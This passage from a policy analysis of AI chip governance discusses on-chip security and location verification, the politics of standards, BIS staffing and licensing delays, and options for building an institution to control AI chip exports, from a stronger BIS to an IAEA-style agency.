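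A secret key would largely solve the copying problem for AI chips. The second problem is harder because a smuggled chip can run in a private data center without anyone's permission. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before going online. This would give regulators a power similar to a phone network's ability to refuse service, but it would also carry the risks of remote shut-off discussed in the previous section.

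### Whether chipmakers would prefer one standard

Gomes argues that chipmakers would rather follow one multilateral standard than several national ones, and compares such a standard to the common civil aviation rules that nearly 200 countries accepted. He offers no direct evidence from chipmakers. His examples of conflicting rules are mostly about AI laws, and a software company can adapt to those more easily than Nvidia can change its chips.

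The argument is strongest for features inside the chip. Nvidia sells much the same hardware around the world, and a different security circuit for each market would require separate designs and tests. The argument is weaker for location reports, since software can produce several formats from the same measurement. Sharing the landmark servers would also save little money. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million over several years.

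Companies' statements at NIST's workshop partly support the claim. Lightman and colleagues report that the companies were willing to agree on shared terms and ways of exchanging data, but few wanted to replace their own systems with a universal one. They were reluctant to reveal proprietary data and did not agree on who should pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association's opposition to compulsory tracking suggests that many chipmakers would prefer no requirement at all. They may well prefer one standard to five, but only once they believe governments will otherwise impose all five.

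A multilateral standard has drawbacks for governments too. They may have to settle for whatever the least willing participant accepts, and they can't change the standard quickly when smugglers find a weakness. A small group of countries could agree sooner, and others could join later if their buyers wanted certified chips. A government without its own chip industry would still be better off with a shared standard than depending on Nvidia's software, because it could choose its own inspectors.

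### Control by large companies and national splits

Large companies do much of the work on technical standards, because they have the engineers and will have to build the products. Caliptra is open for anyone to use, and outsiders can attend its meetings. But according to a presentation from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any two of them can block a change. The four companies also control licensing of the Caliptra name.

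The Open Compute Project's security requirements name Caliptra as the preferred root of trust. If an export rule copied that preference, the four companies behind Caliptra would strongly influence what their competitors had to build. BIS could avoid this by accepting any design that passed the same independent test. Testing companies have interests too. The Semiconductor Engineering article, which presents the requirements very favourably, ends by advertising a company's evaluation service.

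A split between the United States and China is harder to prevent. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible backdoors. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. China already tells state-funded data centers to use domestic chips, so Huawei has little need for an American certificate to sell chips at home.

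The two countries could still share a registry format without sharing security hardware. Each could certify its own chips and exchange records in that format, which would be enough to compare declared stocks. But inspectors would need another way to check the records, because neither country would have much reason to trust the other's certificates.

### Avoiding rules for technology that isn't ready

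A government that makes a standard compulsory too early may lock in a design that doesn't work. The best protection is to specify the result instead of the method. For example, a location standard could set the largest acceptable error and rate of false alarms, and let companies meet those limits with any technology. This approach wouldn't have caught the Infineon flaw, but it would have made SHA-1 easier to replace if chipmakers had left room in the hardware for another method.

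Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026) recommend pilot programmes and purchasing requirements in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*. Governments could start with identity and registry formats, which mostly build on existing technology, and require them first in the chips they buy. Location reports could follow after a regional trial. A compulsory standard for records of computing use should wait until there is a secure counter that outside experts have tried and failed to break.

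## Why no established institution exists and how one could be built

A chip standard needs an agency to enforce it, and in the United States several could claim that role. BIS licenses chip exports, the CHIPS office pays factory grants, and NIST works on standards. All three belong to the Commerce Department, but they work under different laws. The Treasury leads reviews of foreign takeovers and restricts American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. State regulators and utilities decide most grid connections, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees transmission between states. The National Security Council, which advises the president, tries to coordinate these policies, and Congress writes the laws and sets the budgets.

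Other governments divide the work differently:

| | Export licences | Factory subsidies | Data center power and sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS | CHIPS office; Treasury for the tax credit | States, utilities and federal energy regulators |
| European Union | National governments, using a common EU list | National governments, with the Commission's approval | National and local authorities |
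| China | Ministry of Commerce | Industry ministry, national chip fund and local governments | National Development and Reform Commission and local governments |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) | METI | METI's energy agency, utilities and local governments |
| Taiwan | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Ministry of Economic Affairs and the science council | Ministry of Economic Affairs and the state power company |

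Japan comes closest to having a single institution. Its economy ministry, METI, restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023 while also funding Rapidus's factory. The European Commission could not do both, because the Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship a machine to China. China has as many offices involved as the United States, but the Communist Party's leaders can overrule all of them.

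### A rule that BIS did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale see the wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The Commerce Department will still administer the rule. BIS decides on the licences, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Secretary doesn't have to consult the Treasury, although it helped write the rule.

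The government was also divided over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of diverting chips. The Treasury, State and Defense departments all wanted BIS to put it on the Entity List, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Under the regulations, a committee from those departments, Commerce and Energy can add a company by majority vote, so the supporters may have had enough votes. But Commerce chairs the committee, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in a July 2026 letter whether it was still meeting regularly (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November. The department says its investigation began in 2024 and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, which would have made a listing less urgent.

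### What BIS has to work with

BIS has about 500 people to control exports of everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors (Timura and Toussaint 2026, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*). It also investigates imports for possible tariffs and enforces a ban on Chinese software in new cars. The table uses the government's fiscal years, which start in October, except where it gives a calendar year or month.

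| | Earlier | Latest | BIS's request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $191 million (2025) | $235 million (2026) | $450 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (2024) | 299 (2026) | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 (July 2026) | 65 |
| Licence applications processed | Nearly 38,000 (2023) | About 30,500 (calendar 2025) | – |
| Average processing time | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (calendar 2025) | – |

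The 2027 request would nearly double BIS's budget and bring the agency to 1,077 positions, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Congress may not agree. BIS asked for $303 million for 2026 (BIS, 2025) and got $68 million less. The White House has not consistently supported BIS either. In March 2025 its budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, about a tenth of BIS's budget, according to *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter).

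Licensing has fared worse than enforcement. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS gained 182 funded positions between 2013 and 2024, but the unit that handles licences and writes rules grew by only one, from 217 to 218. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign threats. GAO also found that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016.

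Many of the people in those positions have since left. BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, between 2024 and April 2026, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. At least 15 licensing officers had left, as had the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Former officials interviewed for CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* said up to 50 skilled people had left.

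Licences now take longer, though it is hard to say how much longer for AI chips. The average rose from 38 days to 62. BIS reports that it was already 60 days in 2024, so most of the increase came before President Trump returned to office, although Warren blames the current leadership for it. The average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so it leaves out those still waiting, even if they have waited a year.

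Surveys of companies give a much worse picture. Of the exporters who answered CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% said their licences took more than 180 days on average, although BIS is supposed to decide a case or refer it to the president within 90 days. Only 31 companies took part, two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and those with complaints were probably more likely to reply. Companies that sell mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 31% of companies had licences pending for one to two years.

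More staff would not fix all of this. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, so spending five minutes on each would take him over eight hours. A person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control from the top had caused a backlog, and blamed part of the fall in output on a 43-day government shutdown and a drop in applications.

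Officers abroad are even scarcer. Kessler told Congress there were 12, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in the 2025 fiscal year, and officers posted at American embassies made about 88% of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. With 12 officers, that is about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. The checks covered all controlled goods, not just chips.

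Once all of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects were built, BIS would need nine or ten officers to send two of them to each site for three days, twice a year, assuming each officer spent 150 days a year in the field. That is almost as many as it had worldwide in mid-2025. Malaysia would also have to consent. Smuggling may be a large enough problem to justify this. CBS News cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The low end is about 145,000 a year, close to the think tank's middle estimate of 140,000 for 2024.

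Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that more agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, well above BIS's budget, but they depend on a few large cases. Cadence Design Systems alone paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. If BIS had to justify its budget through fines, it would have reason to pursue rich American companies rather than shell companies in Southeast Asia, which are more likely to be smuggling AI chips and less likely to pay.

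Lutnick has also taken some of BIS's existing agents off their cases. The Atlantic reported, according to the conservative site RedState, that three or four BIS agents at a time served in his personal security detail. BIS has fewer than 200 agents, so this was about 2% of them. Commerce acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him.

### Six explanations

The simplest explanation for the lack of an established institution is that the field is young, but this is incomplete. The United States began controlling AI chips in 2022, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened 12 years after the first atomic bombs. Governments can move faster when they want to, though. Britain set up an institute to test AI models in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The field's youth also doesn't explain why the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lost a fifth of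 its staff just as its work on chips was growing.

Old laws are a bigger reason that no such institution exists. The Federal Power Act of 1935 left most decisions about local electricity supply to the states. The law behind the chip tariff dates from 1962, and even the 2018 export control law may not cover computing services. Each agency therefore sees only one part of the problem. If Texas delays grid connections and BIS makes it harder to build in Malaysia, nobody has the job of working out where the chips will go instead. Still, Congress could change these laws, and Japan and Taiwan show that one ministry can hold most of the powers.

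Too few people understand both chips and policy. Companies told CSIS that BIS lacks staff with enough technical knowledge of semiconductors. The government has also lost some of the experts it had. In early 2025 it pushed out Matthew Borman, who had worked there for over 30 years, and Eileen Albanese, who had helped develop the AI chip controls. A former official told CBS News that the bureau had lost its main chip expert. A new institution would have the same problem unless it could keep its experts when the government changed.

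I find the conflict between selling chips and withholding them the most convincing explanation. When BIS announced the remote access rule, it promised in a single sentence to promote American technology around the world and to keep sensitive technology from being misused. An institution with a fixed mandate to do either would limit what the president can offer in a negotiation. In autumn 2025, for example, BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. China responded within days by restricting exports of rare earth magnets, and the two presidents then agreed to a truce under which the United States suspended the rule for a year. BIS had added 465 companies to the Entity List in 2023, but it added none from 9 October 2025 until it listed Megaspeed more than 13 months later. The timing suggests that the pause may have been meant to protect the truce, although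 former officials mostly blame Kessler and Lutnick.

One institution can both promote a technology and check how it is used. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes nuclear power and inspects nuclear facilities, and many countries accepted inspections partly because they wanted help with reactors. The United States has not decided what other countries must do to get its chips, so it has no comparable bargain for an agency to administer.

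Companies have a lot of influence because they know things the government doesn't. Nvidia, for example, knows more than BIS about where its chips are. It also lobbied heavily against the GAIN AI Act. Companies told CSIS that they hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications, which favours large companies over small ones. A former Commerce official told CBS News that staff learned from *The New York Times* about a decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China, and that President Trump and Jensen Huang seemed to have made the decision themselves.

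This shows that companies influence decisions, but not that they kept an institution from being created. Nvidia could not stop the remote access rule, and chipmakers are among the loudest in complaining that BIS is too slow. They would probably welcome an agency that answered their applications quickly but oppose one that could inspect their customers.

Finally, the main international group for controlling such exports, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can't add an item to its list unless all 42 members agree. They include Russia, which has blocked many proposals since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments have worked around this by setting their own controls. In September 2024, BIS set controls on some chipmaking and quantum technology and waived licence requirements for countries with equivalent rules. A year later, the EU added items to its own list that Wassenaar had failed to approve.

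Even without Russia, Wassenaar would lack authority over AI chips because China and Taiwan don't belong to it and its decisions don't bind its members. It also depends on members taking part. Warren asked in July whether BIS was still sending representatives, and Bloomberg's sources said the BIS office responsible for working with allies was completely vacant.

### The researchers who fill the gap

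A small group of think tanks does much of the thinking that a permanent institution would do. In mid-2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that 3 to 12 people were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and another 10 to 20 were working on compute governance. These figures come from one writer asking around and listing people he knew of. They cover only people worried about existential risk, so they leave out the trade lawyers and defence analysts who work on the same rules for other reasons.

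The estimate is probably too low now, because much of the research on distributed training and on-chip monitoring came out in 2025 and 2026. But even tripled, it would be 39 to 96 people, less than half the 218 positions in BIS's licensing unit. Employing 20 researchers for a year would cost $5 million, assuming $250,000 each for pay and overheads. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent the same amount lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

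Four think tanks in Washington employ many of the people in this field: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), CSET, CSIS and RAND. In Britain, the Centre for the Governance of AI also works on AI hardware policy. A large share of the field's funding has come from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It provided $55 million to start CSET in 2019 and has also supported CNAS and RAND.

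Think tanks influence the rules mostly through people who move into government. Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan wrote papers at CSET in 2020 that 80,000 Hours cites to explain why chips matter. Both later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which produced the first broad chip controls. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, also worked there before leading RAND, whose staff gave the White House recommendations for the 2023 executive order on AI. In 2024 CNAS proposed easier exports for chips with security features, and the Chip Security Act calls for the Commerce Department to consider something similar. The government might have acted the same way without think tanks, since military officials had their own reasons to worry about Chinese computing power.

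Critics fairly object that groups with the same funder produce the analysis and supply some of the officials who use it. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, an AI developer that supports chip controls. A public institution would have to publish its budget and answer to Congress. But until one exists, the alternative is mostly research funded by chip companies.

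80,000 Hours recommends that people who want to enter the field spend several years studying or working on chip design, hardware security or semiconductor manufacturing, then take a policy fellowship or a research job. It warns that people who go to Nvidia to learn may speed up AI, or may get used to the salary and stay. In 2023 it was unclear whether governments would hire hardware experts directly. BIS has since asked Congress for 19 positions for engineers in 2025 and 38 for engineers and technical experts in 2026, so there is now some demand, provided Congress funds the positions.

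### Four ways to build an institution

| Option | Powers | Staff | Data it would need | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger BIS | Current powers, plus clear authority over remote access | About 1,100 | Chip sales, locations and data centers' customers | Cloud companies, some chipmakers and members of Congress who want lower spending |
| A new national office | Sets one plan for all agencies, or takes over licensing | 75 to coordinate; over 1,000 to license | The same, plus factory output and grid connections | Commerce, other agencies and the committees that oversee them |
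| An allied group | Common control lists, shared intelligence and joint inspections | A few dozen | Members' licences, refusals and shipment records | Governments that want to set their own controls; toolmakers |
| An international agency | Inspects data centers and factories | Several hundred | A register of chips in every member country | The US and Chinese governments, armed forces and cloud companies |

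**A stronger BIS** would be the quickest option, because the bureau already has offices, agents and legal powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has urged Congress to approve the bureau's full 2027 budget request, but the request favors enforcement over licensing. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asks for 370 more enforcement positions, and the 38 engineers and technical experts would also mainly support enforcement cases. Meanwhile, the remote access rule will bring in license applications from five more countries. Moving 50 of the new enforcement positions to licensing would enlarge the licensing unit by almost a quarter, and chip companies would have reason to support the change.

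Even with more money, BIS would still be part of a department whose secretary is also supposed to promote exports. It wouldn't add a company to the Entity List if the secretary or the president didn't want it to.

A new national office could take a broader view by combining BIS's records of chip sales with the CHIPS office's construction dates and the utilities' connection queues. It could then warn, for example, that a factory would open before the country had anywhere to package its chips. Congress could model it on the Office of the National Cyber Director, which it created in 2021 to coordinate computer security across the government and limited to 75 staff. However, agencies could ignore the new office. The National Security Council already has a coordinating role, and that did not prevent the dispute over Megaspeed.

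Congress could instead create an independent regulator with its own licensing powers and commissioners on fixed terms. The best argument for this is that a president would find it harder to trade away the regulator's decisions, but a president would resist it for the same reason. Fixed terms also protect commissioners less than they used to, since President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. And while staff were moving from BIS to the new agency, smugglers would face even less enforcement than they do now.

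**An allied group** would cover the relevant companies, which are in several countries. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 for countries in the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and Singapore took part in the first meeting, and Taiwan attended as a guest. Its declaration is not a treaty, and it focuses more on investment and secure supply than on refusing exports. Less than a year later, BIS put Singapore on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion. For Pax Silica to become a control body, members would have to tell each other which licences they refuse, so that a buyer refused by Japan could not get the same machine from the Netherlands.

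From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. Like Wassenaar, it needed unanimity, but the Soviet Union wasn't a member and so couldn't block decisions. CoCom left enforcement to each country. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet navy machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and the Americans discovered this only years later. A successor for AI chips would need joint inspections as well as a common list. The Dutch government, which is already trying to stop the MATCH Act, might not accept such inspections.

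An agency like the IAEA could check rivals as well as allies, and its staff would be manageable. If two inspectors spent three days at each of 1,000 large data centers four times a year, the work would take 24,000 inspector-days, or 160 inspectors each working 150 days a year. The IAEA has roughly 300 inspectors among about 2,500 staff. A lower size threshold would add many more sites. The draft treaty from MIRI researchers would require inspecting every cluster of more than 16 H100s, which would take a much larger agency.

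The more serious problem is that the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, might refuse inspection. The IAEA does not inspect the nuclear arsenals of the United States, Russia or China. If the United States and China claimed a similar exemption for AI, inspectors could examine only about 10% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 survey. The agency would be worth having only if both countries let it into their data centers, and neither has shown any sign that it would. A group of allied countries could at least test the inspection methods on its own members first.

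### The case for the existing agencies

CSIS concludes that the problems with licensing are mainly administrative and that the government can solve them with its existing powers. It recommends that an outside body monitor the legal deadlines, that BIS tell applicants where their cases stand, and that career staff decide routine cases without waiting for senior officials. BIS's record supports this conclusion. In 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days, with about the same number of licensing positions as a decade earlier.

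Kessler would reply that faster decisions aren't necessarily better ones. He told Congress that the previous administration had "rubber-stamped" licences for sensitive technology, and BIS did approve 85% of the applications it processed in 2023. But a high approval rate may just mean companies seldom apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse. CSIS's proposal would let officials spend more time on difficult cases, so speed and good judgement don't conflict much.

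A single powerful body would also be easier to capture, because a company would have to win over only one set of officials. For example, from 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it. By the early 1970s, critics thought it was neglecting safety for the industry's sake. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission. METI could develop the same problem, since it subsidises the companies whose exports it controls.

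Having several agencies involved lets opponents of a bad decision at one turn to another. When Commerce was reluctant to restrict remote access, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule themselves. Licence reviews by the Defense, Energy and State departments offer a similar check. However, GAO found that BIS doesn't give these departments easy access to all the relevant information and has sometimes removed conditions they had agreed on without asking them. Fixing these problems would cost much less than creating an agency.

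The same arrangement let Commerce delay for more than a year while other departments pressed it to act, so I would not rely on it without changes. Congress could require BIS to hold a vote within 30 days when two departments ask it to list a company, and could have an independent office count chips and publish the totals. That office would need access to BIS's and Nvidia's records but no power to grant licences, so a company would gain little by capturing it. On 20 November 2026, Commerce's inspector general began reviewing how BIS oversees advanced chips. The review could help determine how much of the delay came from a lack of staff and how much from officials who would not let the staff act.
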